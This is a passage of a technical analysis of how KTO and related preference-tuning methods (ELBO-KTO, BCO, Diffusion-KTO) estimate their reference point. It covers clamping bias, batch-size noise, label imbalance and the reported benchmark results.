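where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. At μ = 0 this is s · φ(0), or 0.4 standard errors. The standard deviation falls from s to 0.58s. In the table, the log-ratio of a single mismatched pair has a standard deviation of 20 nats, so s is 10 for four pairs and 3.5 for 32.

| Mean before clamping | Mean after, m = 4 | Standard deviation after, m = 4 | Mean after, m = 32 | Standard deviation after, m = 32 |
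|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| +10 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 3.5 |

The middle row is realistic. In the earlier dataset where half the answers contained bullet lists, the mismatched average had an expected value of zero even after the policy had moved a long way. A logged KL of 4 nats in such a run could be entirely clamped noise.

Clamping biases the estimate upward but never moves it further from the true z0. If A is positive, nothing changes. If A is negative, replacing it with zero reduces the error from z0 + |A| to z0, because the true z0 is at least zero. This holds for every batch, so clamping cannot increase the mean squared error, whatever the distribution of A.

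The guarantee holds only if the target is a KL divergence. If the intended reference point is instead the average log-ratio of the dataset's outputs, as in the best case for the biased estimate, the correct value can be negative. For example, if the true value is −10 and the batch average is −12, clamping the average to zero increases the error from 2 nats to 10.

Clamping can partly offset an underestimate from off-policy outputs. Suppose the true divergence is 4 nats and the mismatched average has a mean of zero. With four pairs, clamping raises the expected estimate to 4.0, which matches the true value by chance. With 32 pairs, clamping raises it only to 1.4. The larger batch therefore has more bias, but it is still better overall because its root-mean-square error is 3.3 nats, compared with 5.8 for the smaller batch.

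The clamp affects desirable and undesirable outputs differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues observe that a reference point that cannot be negative lets the loss saturate faster for undesirable outputs. Suppose training has lowered the log-ratios of most outputs, so that A is −15, and an undesirable output has a log-ratio of −20. Without the clamp, the output is 5 nats below the reference point, and σ' is 0.235 at β = 0.1. With the clamp, it is 20 nats below, and σ' is 0.105. For a desirable output with a log-ratio of +5, the clamp raises σ' from 0.105 to 0.235. When A is negative, the clamp therefore shifts the emphasis of training from suppressing undesirable outputs to promoting desirable ones.

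### Noise from small batches

If the m log-ratios in a batch were independent and each had variance v, their average would have variance v/m. The shifted pairs come close to this. No two of them contain the same prompt or the same output, but the output in (x_1, y_2) and the prompt in (x_2, y_3) come from the same example. If unusual prompts tend to come with unusual outputs, neighbouring log-ratios will be correlated. With a correlation of ρ between neighbours, and examples in random order, the variance for three or more pairs is

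Var(A) = v · (1 + 2ρ) / m

If the correlation between neighbouring pairs is ρ = 0.1, 32 pairs give about the same precision as 27 independent ones. Only neighbouring pairs can be correlated, so ρ cannot exceed 0.5 and the dependence can at most double the variance.

The order of the data can matter much more. If a file groups examples by topic, length or source, the pairs within a batch are similar, so averaging them removes less of the noise.

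One extreme pair can also dominate the average of a small batch. A log-ratio of 80 nats adds 20 nats to the average over four pairs but only 2.5 nats to the average over 32.

The noise is zero at the first training step and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. It also grows with output length. If tokens contribute independently, a spread of 20 nats at 1,000 tokens corresponds to 6.3 nats at 100 tokens. With four pairs, the standard error would be 10 nats for the long outputs and 3.2 nats for the short ones, so no single batch size suits every dataset.

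The software already has the m mismatched log-ratios, so a developer can estimate the noise in A with almost no extra computation. The standard deviation of these log-ratios divided by √m is an approximate standard error for A. Logging it would help the developer judge whether changes in the KL curve are larger than chance would produce. The standard error does not measure off-policy bias, which can be large even when all the log-ratios are similar.

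### Why noise biases the average update

An unbiased but noisy reference point still gives the wrong gradient on average, as the earlier case of an error of 20 nats in either direction illustrated. The reason is that the weight σ' is a nonlinear function of ẑ0. Write z̄ for the expected estimate and t for β · [r(x,y) − z̄]. When the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

E[ σ'(β · [r(x,y) − ẑ0]) ] ≈ σ'(t) + ½ · β² · Var(ẑ0) · σ'''(t)

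The term linear in the error averages to zero, but the term that depends on the curvature of σ' does not. Noise lowers the average weight near the peak of σ', where the curve bends downwards, and raises it for distant examples in the tails, where the curve bends upwards. At β = 0.1, the curvature changes sign 13 nats from the reference point.

The next table again assumes a spread of 20 nats per pair and β = 0.1. The third column shows the upward shift from clamping when A has a mean of zero. The last two columns assume unclamped, normally distributed noise around the correct value. They are calculated from the full average because the approximation is poor for the smallest batches.

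| Pairs averaged | Standard error | Shift from clamping | Average σ' at the reference point | Average σ' 40 nats away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 5.6 | 0.182 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.207 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 0.225 | 0.022 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.243 | 0.019 |
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.018 |

If the estimate has no noise, an example at the reference point has 14 times the weight of one 40 nats away. The ratio falls to 8 when the estimate uses four pairs and to 5 when it uses two. Noise therefore weakens KTO's tendency to give little weight to examples that the policy already handles well or gets badly wrong. With 32 pairs the effect is small.

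The same error also applies to every example in the batch, so it does not average out within one update. If ẑ0 is 10 nats too high, all the examples with high log-ratios gain weight and those with low log-ratios lose it. The error may have the opposite sign on the next step. Over many steps these swings largely cancel, but the effect of the curvature remains.

Jindal and colleagues prove bounds on this kind of bias for diffusion language models, where the log-ratios themselves are noisy.

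### Averaging across devices before clamping

When several devices share an estimate, the result can depend on whether averaging or clamping comes first. If four devices have averages of −6, 2, −4 and 4, averaging before clamping gives an estimate of 0, while clamping before averaging gives 1.5.

By Jensen's inequality, clamping before averaging across devices gives a result at least as high as averaging first. The difference matters most with many devices and small microbatches. Take eight devices with four pairs each, a standard deviation of 20 nats per pair and a true mean of zero. Averaging first gives an estimate based on 32 pairs, with an upward shift of 1.4 nats. Clamping first leaves the shift at 4.0 nats, the value for four pairs, regardless of the number of devices. It doesn't reduce the noise, since the estimate's standard deviation is 2.1 nats either way.

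Hugging Face's 2025 code averages before clamping, but a developer who writes a distributed version from the KTO paper's formula could easily clamp first, because the formula defines the clamped estimate for a single microbatch.

### Gradient accumulation does not help

With gradient accumulation, eight microbatches of four examples give an effective batch size of 32. For most losses, the update is the same as for a single batch of 32, apart from rounding.

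For KTO, accumulating gradients over microbatches is not equivalent to using a larger batch, because each microbatch has its own ẑ0. The noise in ẑ0 passes through the clamp and the nonlinear weight before the gradients are combined. Adding more microbatches makes the update less random, but the update still converges to the average produced by estimates from four pairs. On one device, the upward shift from clamping therefore stays at 4.0 nats instead of falling to 1.4, and the average σ' at the reference point stays at 0.207 instead of rising to 0.243.

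Hugging Face warns in its documentation that the KL estimate will still be poor if the batch at each step is too small, even when the effective batch is large.

The trainer could avoid this problem without extra computation. The policy does not change until the optimiser updates it, so all eight microbatches can share one estimate. The trainer would first score the mismatched pairs from all eight, keeping one log-ratio per pair. It would then average the log-ratios, clamp the average once, and use that value in all eight training passes. Scoring requires no gradients, so it takes little extra memory.

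#### What batch size do the developers recommend?

| Source | Examples per step | Effective batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | At least 2 | 8 to 128 |
| Hugging Face | At least 4 | 16 to 128 |

The shift needs a microbatch of at least two examples, and Hugging Face's 2025 code stops with an error if a device has only one. Meeting this minimum doesn't make the estimate accurate. With a standard deviation of 20 nats per pair, the standard error is 14 nats for two pairs and 10 nats for four.

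The experiments in the KTO paper all use an effective batch size of 32, so they do not show how results depend on it. The effective batch size also does not determine the noise in ẑ0. One microbatch of 32 and 16 microbatches of two give the same effective batch size, but the standard error of ẑ0 is four times as large with microbatches of two.

A more useful rule sets the number of pairs by the error that training can tolerate. A standard error of e nats requires about (spread/e)² pairs. With a spread of 20 nats, that is 16 pairs for a standard error of 5 and 100 pairs for one of 2. At β = 0.1, an error of 5 nats changes σ' by at most 0.048, so 16 pairs per step seems a reasonable minimum for long outputs, and four may be enough for short ones. The pairs can be on different devices if the software averages across them before clamping.

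### One value for all prompts

A larger batch reduces the noise in ẑ0, but all prompts in the batch still share one reference point. Even the exact average of their true reference points would be wrong for most prompts.

Suppose a batch has two prompts with true divergences of 2 and 30 nats. The exact average is 16, which is 14 nats too high for the first prompt and 14 too low for the second. An output whose log-ratio equals its own prompt's divergence should have a σ' of 0.25, but using the average with β = 0.1 reduces this to 0.159 for either prompt.

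Such differences can arise from response length alone. At the earlier rate of 0.02 nats per token, the divergence is 2 nats for a prompt that calls for 100 tokens and 30 nats for one that calls for 1,500.

#### The normaliser no longer cancels

An exact z0 for each prompt removes log Z(x) from the distance between an output and its reference point. A shared value does not. With z̄ for the shared value and m(x) for the policy's average reward on prompt x (not the batch size m), the earlier formulas for the optimal policy give

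r(x,y) − z̄ = r*(x,y)/β − log Z(x) − z̄

r(x,y) − z̄ = [r*(x,y) − m(x)] / β + [z0(x) − z̄]

The first line still contains log Z(x). In the second line, the first bracket is the advantage that would remain with an exact z0, and the second bracket is an error that depends only on the prompt.

The error on a prompt depends on how far the policy has moved on that prompt, not on how generously raters score it. If raters add the same bonus h to the reward of every answer, r*(x,y)/β and log Z(x) both rise by h/β, so the log-ratio stays the same. At the optimum, the true divergence is zero on a prompt where all answers are equally good, however high their rewards, and large on a prompt where a few rare answers are much better than the rest.

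This limits what one of the KTO paper's theorems implies for training. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if z0 stays fixed, adding a prompt-specific amount to the reward changes the values that people assign to outputs, even though the optimal policy and the preferences between outputs stay the same. The theorem applies the value function to the reward itself, whereas KTO training applies it to the log-ratio, which the added amount does not change. A shared ẑ0 therefore causes errors in training only when the KL divergence differs between prompts.

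#### How the weights come to depend on the prompt

Suppose each of the two prompts has a desirable output 5 nats above its own reference point and an undesirable one 5 nats below it. With exact reference points, σ' would be 0.235 for all four outputs.

| True z0 | Label | Log-ratio | Distance from the shared value of 16 | σ' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Desirable | 7 | −9 | 0.206 |
| 2 | Undesirable | −3 | −19 | 0.113 |
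| 30 | Desirable | 35 | +19 | 0.113 |
| 30 | Undesirable | 25 | +9 | 0.206 |

The desirable output has 1.8 times the weight of the undesirable one on the low-divergence prompt and 0.55 times the weight on the other. This is equivalent to using a different ratio of λ_D to λ_U for each prompt. With equal numbers of each label, both ratios are outside the range of 1 to 1.5 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

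This pattern may help. Where the policy has already moved a long way, training puts more weight on lowering an undesirable output that the policy had made much more likely, and less on raising a desirable one further. Where the policy has barely moved, training mainly promotes the good output. A shared value could therefore weakly limit further divergence on prompts where it is already large, which an exact z0 for each prompt would not do. But when prompts differ in divergence only because of answer length, this limit has little to do with quality, and training would concentrate on promoting good short answers and suppressing bad long ones.

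#### Would separate estimates be better?

Estimating z0 separately for each prompt from its own mismatched pair would probably not reduce the error. If noise accounted for the whole spread of 20 nats, the typical error of each estimate would be 20 nats. In a batch of 32 where half the prompts have a true z0 of 2 nats and half have 30, the shared average has an error of 3.5 nats from noise and 14 from sharing one value, which combine to 14.4. This comparison leaves out the off-policy bias, which affects both methods.

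Increasing the batch to 128 pairs would reduce the combined error only from 14.4 to 14.1 nats, because almost all of the error comes from using one value for all prompts. Adding pairs therefore helps only until the sampling noise is small compared with the differences between prompts.

When outputs are sampled fresh from the policy, a separate estimate for each prompt can be much more accurate than a shared average. In Amini and colleagues' film-review experiment, estimates from one sampled output per prompt had a typical error of about 3.6 nats. A shared average would have a much larger error if prompts differed in divergence by as much as in the example.

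Dividing each log-ratio by the length of its output would remove differences due only to length. In the example with 0.02 nats per token, both prompts would have a reference point of 0.02. The family of losses that Ethayarajh and colleagues define allows such a normalising factor, but KTO sets it to one. With the factor, β would have to be much larger to give the same curvature, and the reference point would no longer be a KL divergence between whole outputs. Prompts would still differ in how much the policy has changed per token, which a shared value cannot correct for.

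## Using the average log-ratio of the batch's own examples

A trainer already scores every output with its own prompt to compute the loss, so averaging these matched log-ratios gives a reference point without any mismatched pairs. By the earlier count, this reduces the compute for a KTO step from six units to four. It also changes what the reference point measures, because training acts directly on the matched pairs.

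### Judging good outputs against bad ones

An early form of this idea appears in ContextualAI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the guide to a code library that accompanied a 2023 technical report on KTO. The guide includes a tutorial method called simple KTO, which judges each desirable output against the undesirable outputs in the batch, and each undesirable output against the desirable ones. Write r̄_D for the average log-ratio of the batch's desirable outputs and r̄_U for that of its undesirable outputs. Then

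reference point for a desirable output = r̄_U

reference point for an undesirable output = r̄_D

The guide calls both values KL divergences, although the outputs come from the dataset, not the policy. Its formula for undesirable outputs applies β to the reference point but not to the log-ratio, which looks like a misplaced bracket.

Both reference points are zero at the first step. Training then raises r̄_D and lowers r̄_U, so the reference point for good outputs falls while the one for bad outputs rises. The table shows the slope σ' for an average output of either label at β = 0.1, both with these reference points and with a single one halfway between the two averages.

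| r̄_D | r̄_U | σ' with cross-class reference points | σ' with the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| +5 | −5 | 0.197 | 0.235 |
| +10 | −10 | 0.105 | 0.197 |
| +20 | −20 | 0.018 | 0.105 |

By the last row, typical examples contribute very little. The largest weights go to desirable outputs with log-ratios near −20 and undesirable ones near +20, which look like outputs with the opposite label. Some of these are hard examples that the policy still needs to learn, but others are probably mislabelled. Cross-class reference points therefore remove much of KTO's protection against wrong labels.

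Clamping would give the two labels unequal weight. In the last row, it would raise the reference point for desirable outputs from −20 to zero and leave the one for undesirable outputs at +20. An average desirable output would then have a σ' of 0.105, about six times the 0.018 of an average undesirable one.

If a batch contains one good and one bad output, the distance for each is the full difference between their log-ratios. DPO uses the same margin, but simple KTO passes it through σ instead of log σ. The method needs both labels in every batch. ContextualAI says this is how it differs from the library's main KTO trainer, which doesn't need both.

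### Why matched outputs may be misleading

Matched outputs are a poor sample of what the policy would typically write. An output often enters an approval dataset because someone found it clearly good or clearly bad, and training then raises the log-ratios of good outputs and lowers those of bad ones. Matched outputs are therefore likely to have extreme log-ratios, which is an argument for scoring outputs with the wrong prompts instead.

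This objection is strongest when the estimate uses only one label, as the cross-class method does. As described earlier, a log-ratio splits into an output part and a fit part. Before clamping, the mismatched average measures the output part, and the matched average adds the average fit of the batch's own pairs. Training raises the fit of desirable outputs and lowers that of undesirable ones, so the extremes partly cancel if the two labels are balanced.

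In the earlier example of a shared format, desirable outputs had log-ratios of 20, undesirable ones 10 and mismatched pairs 15. The matched average for a balanced batch is also 15. If a batch contains only desirable outputs, the matched average is 20. A typical output's log-ratio then equals the reference point, however far training has raised it, so the output's updates never shrink.

Random variation in the labels also adds noise. If desirable outputs have log-ratios of +20 and undesirable ones −20, a batch of eight with four of each averages 0, but a batch with six desirable outputs and two undesirable ones averages +10. When each label is equally likely, this variation alone gives the average a standard deviation of 7 nats.

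### The plain batch mean in ELBO-KTO

Jindal and colleagues use the matched average in ELBO-KTO, their version of KTO for diffusion language models. Because these models can fill in tokens in many orders, computing the exact probability of an output is impractical. ELBO-KTO therefore replaces each log-probability with a lower bound on it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To estimate the bound, the trainer hides a random number l of the output's L tokens, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and multiplies the sum by L/l. It averages the result over several random choices of hidden tokens.

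Write r̂_i for the policy's estimated bound minus the reference model's on example i. The reference point and the loss are

b̂0 = (1/m) · Σ_i r̂_i

loss = (1/m) · Σ_i λ_i · [1 − σ( β · s_i · (r̂_i − b̂0) )]

where s_i is +1 for a desirable output and −1 for an undesirable one. The trainer treats b̂0 as a constant and does not clamp it. Mismatched pairs would be especially expensive here, because each would need its own set of random maskings.

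#### What the theorems bound

Jindal and colleagues study the noise from random masking. Let v be the variance of one estimated log-ratio and c the covariance between two in the same batch. All their bounds use the average variance of the centred values r̂_i − b̂0:

Ψ = (m − 1)/m · (v − c)

For the loss, with λ_max the larger of λ_D and λ_U, they prove

|bias| ≤ λ_max · (β/4) · E[√Ψ]

variance ≤ (λ_max · β/4)² · E[Ψ]

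The bound on the gradient's bias has two terms:

|bias| ≤ λ_max · β²/(6√3) · E[√Ψ] · G + λ_max · (β/4) · E[√V]

Here G is an upper limit on the size of a log-ratio's gradient, and V is the average squared error that masking adds to that gradient. The first term comes from noise in the gradient weights and the second from noise in the gradients they multiply. The bound on the gradient's variance has the same two sources. More maskings reduce both, and using the same maskings for the policy and the reference model reduces v.

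With β = 0.1, λ_max = 1 and √Ψ at 5 nats, the bias in the loss is at most 0.125, compared with a starting loss of 0.5. The actual bias is probably much smaller. If the noise is symmetric, its first-order effect averages to zero, and a second-order approximation gives a maximum bias of about 0.012.

The theorems measure these errors against the same loss with the masking noise removed. That loss still uses the batch mean as its reference point, so the KL divergence does not enter the comparison. An ordinary language model gives exact log-probabilities, so v, c and every bound are zero, even if the batch mean is 50 nats away from z0. The theorems also treat the difference between the two ELBOs as the true log-ratio, although it may be above or below the real one.

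#### In what sense the mean is the best baseline

A lemma in the paper states that the batch mean is the best constant baseline. The proof is short. For any other value b shared by the batch, write

r̂_i − b = (r̂_i − b̂0) − (b − b̂0)

The first brackets add up to zero over the batch, so the covariances between the two brackets cancel, which leaves

Ψ_b = Ψ + Var(b − b̂0)

So no shared baseline can give a smaller Ψ than the mean. But as Jindal and colleagues note, the lemma does not determine the baseline's level, because adding a constant to b̂0 leaves the variance unchanged. The mean is the unique best choice only if the baseline's expected value must equal the noise-free batch mean, and that condition already assumes the batch mean is the right target.

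#### Results on LLaDA

The experiments tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, for one pass over the training data in batches of eight examples. GPT-4o-mini compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's, judging each pair in both orders. Ties were split equally between the two models.

| Answers compared with the original model's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
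| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| Dataset's desirable answers | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Dataset's undesirable answers | 47.3% | 40.0% |

The developers of LLaDA 1.5, a released model, tuned it on about 350,000 comparisons from other data, so it is not a controlled baseline. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave ELBO-KTO 63.8% and 62.2%. GSM8K accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.8% after training on UltraFeedback, while scores on four other tests changed by less than one point.

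An ablation compares the batch mean with no baseline, which is the same as a reference point of zero.

| β | Learning rate | Win rate without baseline | Win rate with batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 64.7% |
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5% | 64.8% |

The gain is between five and nine points. Reduced variance is unlikely to explain much of it. With batches of eight and independent masking noise, subtracting the mean lowers Ψ only from v to 7v/8, which reduces the noise in each centred value by about 6%. The change in the level of the reference point is a more plausible cause. At the same learning rate, the gain is larger at β = 0.2 than at β = 0.1, as expected if the harm depends on β times the error. The ablation supports using the batch mean rather than zero, but it does not compare the batch mean with mismatched pairs.

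### How batch size and label balance move the mean

An example's own log-ratio is part of the batch mean, which pulls the reference point towards it. For a batch of m,

r_i − b̂0 = (m − 1)/m · (r_i − average of the other log-ratios)

In a batch of one good and one bad output, the factor is 1/2, so each output's log-ratio differs from the reference point by half the DPO margin, as in the earlier microbatch with a single comparison. This has the same effect as halving β inside the logistic function. The factor is 7/8 with eight examples and close to one with 32.

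Having unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples causes a larger problem. Suppose again that desirable outputs have log-ratios of +20 and undesirable ones −20, with β = 0.1.

| Share of desirable outputs | Batch mean | σ', desirable | σ', undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −16 | 0.026 | 0.240 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 90% | +16 | 0.240 | 0.026 |

The mean moves towards the log-ratios of the outputs with the more common label, so the rarer outputs are far from the reference point and lose most of their weight. With one desirable output for every nine undesirable ones, the undesirable outputs together have 83 times the weight of the desirable one. Setting λ_D to 9 corrects for the difference in numbers, but the undesirable outputs still have about 9 times the weight.

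Jindal and colleagues tested unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples on kto-mix-14k, with λ_D and λ_U set to compensate for the imbalance. Removing desirable examples lowered the win rate much more than removing undesirable ones. The shift in the batch mean may have contributed to both declines, but it works against whichever label is rarer, so it does not by itself explain the difference.

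### Binary Classifier Optimization

Averaging each label separately and taking the midpoint avoids this shift. In the table, the midpoint is 0 in every row. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, arrive at this reference point by a different route. Their method, BCO, trains the policy as a classifier that predicts whether an output received a thumbs-up. The score is β times the log-ratio, minus a shift δ:

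loss = −log σ(β·r − δ) if the output is desirable

loss = −log σ(δ − β·r) if the output is undesirable

#### The bound on the DPO loss

Take a preferred and a rejected output, with log-ratios r_w and r_l, and write

a = β·r_w − δ, b = δ − β·r_l

Multiplying out gives

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)

The last two terms are positive, so the left side is larger than 1 + e^(−(a+b)). Taking logarithms,

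−log σ(a) − log σ(b) > −log σ(a + b)

The left side is the classification loss for the two outputs. Since a + b = β·(r_w − r_l), the right side is the DPO loss. The shift δ cancels in the sum, so the bound holds for any δ.

The gap between the two losses depends on e^(−a) + e^(−b), which Jung and colleagues call the error term. The product of its two parts does not depend on δ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting a = b gives

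δ = β · (r_w + r_l)/2

Suppose the preferred output has a log-ratio of −10, the rejected one −30, and β is 0.1. The DPO loss is 0.13. The classification loss is 1.36 with δ = 0, but 0.63 with the best shift, δ = −2. The shift helps because both log-ratios have fallen. Without it, the preferred output's log-ratio has to rise above zero before its score is on the correct side.

For data without pairs, BCO uses one value for the whole dataset, again halfway between the labels:

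δ = β · (r̄_D + r̄_U)/2

where the averages are now over the dataset. Jung and colleagues describe this as the average implied reward, which is only accurate if the two labels are equally common.

The proof that this shift is optimal applies to a single pair. To extend it to a dataset, assume that the log-ratios of each label follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations s_D and s_U. Minimising the average error term then gives

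δ = β · (r̄_D + r̄_U)/2 + β² · (s_U² − s_D²)/4

The midpoint is therefore optimal if the two spreads are equal. With β = 0.1 and spreads of 20 nats for desirable outputs and 30 for undesirable ones, the best reference point is 12.5 nats above the midpoint.

The bound is also less informative when every prompt has only one output. It still holds for any pairing of good and bad outputs, but the paired outputs then answer different prompts, so the normaliser log Z(x) no longer cancels. The link to DPO is therefore weaker for the approval data that BCO is meant for than for comparison data split into separate labels.

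#### Saturation on one side

BCO also weights examples differently from KTO. For a desirable output, it replaces KTO's σ' factor with σ(δ − β·r), which is 0.5 at the reference point and approaches 1 as the log-ratio falls, whereas KTO's factor falls from 0.25 to nearly zero. At β = 0.1, a desirable output 40 nats below the reference point has a factor of 0.98 in BCO and 0.018 in KTO. BCO therefore continues to learn from examples that the policy gets badly wrong, but it also gives mislabelled ones nearly full weight.

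### Is KTO's reference point flawed?

Jung and colleagues argue that clamping the reference point at zero obstructs KTO training. They reason that KTO pushes desirable outputs above the reference point and undesirable ones below it, so the average log-ratio stays near the reference point. They equate this average with −KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which must fall for the policy to move away from the reference model. Since the reference point cannot go below zero, they conclude that KTO holds the policy too close to the reference model.

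The first step correctly describes a tendency. With a desirable output at a log-ratio of −10, an undesirable one at −30 and a reference point of zero, the values of σ' are 0.197 and 0.045 at β = 0.1. Training therefore pushes the desirable output up more than four times as hard as it pushes the undesirable one down, which tends to bring the average log-ratio back towards zero. With the reference point at −20, the two pushes are equal. But the label alone sets the direction of each push, so the reference point does not determine the average.

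The second step requires the outputs to come from the reference model. The earlier identity shows that, for outputs from any other source, the average log-ratio can rise as the policy improves. Jung and colleagues justify the assumption by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preference data, but they use only the preferred responses, while the average also includes the rejected ones.

Their measurements of divergence have the same limitation. They report that BCO and DPO reach a similar, relatively high divergence, while KTO and the classifier without a shift stay lower. They calculate divergence from the log-ratios of dataset outputs, so a policy that makes both preferred and rejected outputs less likely appears to have a high divergence. DPO is known to do this, which does not necessarily mean it has learned better.

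If the argument is correct, it is an objection to using the KL divergence at all, not only to the clamp. An exact KL divergence is never negative either, so replacing the estimate with the true z0 would not lower the reference point below zero and would usually raise it. BCO's shift should therefore be seen as a different reference point, not as a better estimate of z0.

The most direct evidence against the estimate comes from a training curve for Llama-3.1-8B, which Jung and colleagues trained with KTO on Capybara, a dataset of conversations. The reference point fell to zero early and stayed there. The average before clamping was probably clearly negative, because noise would have made an average close to zero positive in many batches. The model had already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, a case where Ethayarajh and colleagues expect an underestimate. In such a run, the extra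 scoring of mismatched pairs produces only a constant zero.

### What the BCO experiments compare

Jung and colleagues tuned Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion. On UltraFeedback and Capybara, they used β = 0.1 for all methods and asked GPT-4o to compare the outputs with the datasets' preferred responses. BCO performed about as well as DPO in most cases. KTO and the classifier with δ fixed at zero were both better than supervised fine-tuning but generally worse than DPO.

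Adding the shift to that classifier improved its win rates. This is the cleanest test of the reference point because nothing else in the loss changes. KTO and BCO differ in both the reference point and the shape of the loss, so comparing them cannot show how much harm the clamp does. Running KTO with BCO's midpoint would separate the two effects. ELBO-KTO's ablation is close to this experiment, since it keeps KTO's logistic function and replaces zero with the batch mean, but it covers only diffusion language models.

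Output length may account for part of the gain in these win rates. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Capybara, BCO's answers averaged 417 tokens, against 387 for DPO, 324 for the classifier without a shift and 323 for KTO. Jung and colleagues cite the similar lengths of the last two as a sign that KTO behaves like the unshifted classifier. They also observe that length is roughly proportional to measured performance. The judge, GPT-4o, could produce this pattern by favouring longer answers, although they instructed it to ignore length.

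Three further benchmarks tested models tuned on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of individual responses. A score of 4 counted as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down. MT-Bench scores multi-turn answers out of ten, and the other two columns show win rates in percent.

| Model | Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
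| | DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| | KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| | BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| | KTO | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| | BCO | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO scores higher than KTO in all six comparisons. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are much larger than the variation between random seeds, and longer answers cannot easily explain them because the benchmark adjusts for length. On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals overlap.

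The class weights in the HelpSteer2 experiments may have disadvantaged KTO. Only 38.65% of the examples had a thumbs-up, and Jung and colleagues report setting λ_U to 1.58 to compensate. But they define λ_U as the weight on thumbs-down examples, which were already the majority. If λ_D was 1, the ratio λ_D·n_D / (λ_U·n_U) was 0.40, far below the range of 1 to 1.5 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. Setting λ_D to 1.58 instead would have given a ratio of 1.0, so the reported setting may be a misprint. For BCO, they balanced the labels by repeating thumbs-up examples. If the setting is as printed, we can infer little about KTO's reference point from its weaker results on this dataset.

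The criticism is therefore strongest for models already fine-tuned on the same data, where the estimate can fall to zero and stop responding to training. The experiments also give good reason to prefer the midpoint over zero in a classification loss. They do not show that clamping causes KTO's lower scores, or that an accurate estimate of z0 would perform badly.

### Averaging over past steps

BCO stabilises δ with an exponential moving average. With a decay *a* between 0 and 1, the new value at each step is *a* times the old value plus (1 − *a*) times the current batch's estimate. The moving average also provides an average for a label that is missing from the current batch.

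Averaging over past steps reduces noise but makes the reference point lag behind training. For independent batches, the moving average multiplies the standard error by √((1 − a)/(1 + a)). If the true value changes steadily, the average lags by about a/(1 − a) steps. The table is for a standard error of 10 nats per batch and a true average that falls by 0.05 nats per step, reaching −20 at step 400.

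| Method | Standard error | Error from lag at step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Current batch only | 10 | 0 |
| Moving average, a = 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Moving average, a = 0.99 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Equal average of all steps so far | 0.5 | 10.0 |

A decay of 0.9 removes most of the noise with very little lag. An equal average of all steps is the least noisy, but it includes values from the start of training, when the policy was identical to the reference model, so in this example it is only halfway to the current value.

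This difference matters for Hugging Face's implementation of BCO, which TRL now lists among its experimental trainers. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* documentation doesn't give a formula for the shift, so it is unclear from the documentation whether the implementation matches the paper. To match, the code would have to average the rewards for each label separately, take the midpoint of the two averages and give recent steps exponentially more weight. A single running mean of all rewards would move towards the average for the more common label, and weighting all steps equally would add the lag in the last row. Repeating examples of the rarer label, as Jung and colleagues did on HelpSteer2, would correct the imbalance but not the lag.

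The trainer also has an option for cases where the two labels come from different kinds of prompt. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so most thumbs-up data comes from writing prompts and most thumbs-down data from coding prompts. Without a correction, the midpoint averages over two different sets of tasks. The option trains a second classifier on the prompts to estimate how much more common each kind is under one label than the other, and by default limits this ratio to between 0.5 and 10.

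*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a moving average to KTO's reference point, which it defines as the KL divergence averaged over all prompts in the dataset. The method aims to make reasoning models more factual. It multiplies the log-ratio of each reasoning token by a weight that depends on the type of reasoning step, but the definition of the reference point leaves these weights out. If the reasoning has a log-ratio of 20 nats and an average weight of 1.2, the loss compares about 24 nats with an unweighted divergence, and smoothing would not remove the resulting offset. With Qwen3-8B, the method was more accurate than KTO on a question-answering test (37.3% against 35.5%), but this comparison tests the weights, not the moving average.

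### Diffusion-KTO still uses unrelated pairs

Diffusion-KTO (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*) adapts KTO to image generators by applying its loss to individual denoising steps, in which the model turns a noisy image into a slightly cleaner one. It also computes its reference point from a batch average, but it averages the log-ratios of mismatched pairs, in which the noisy and cleaner images are unrelated, and then clamps the average at zero. The training data contain 237,530 desirable images and 690,538 undesirable ones, so the policy is learning to avoid about three-quarters of the images available for the estimate.

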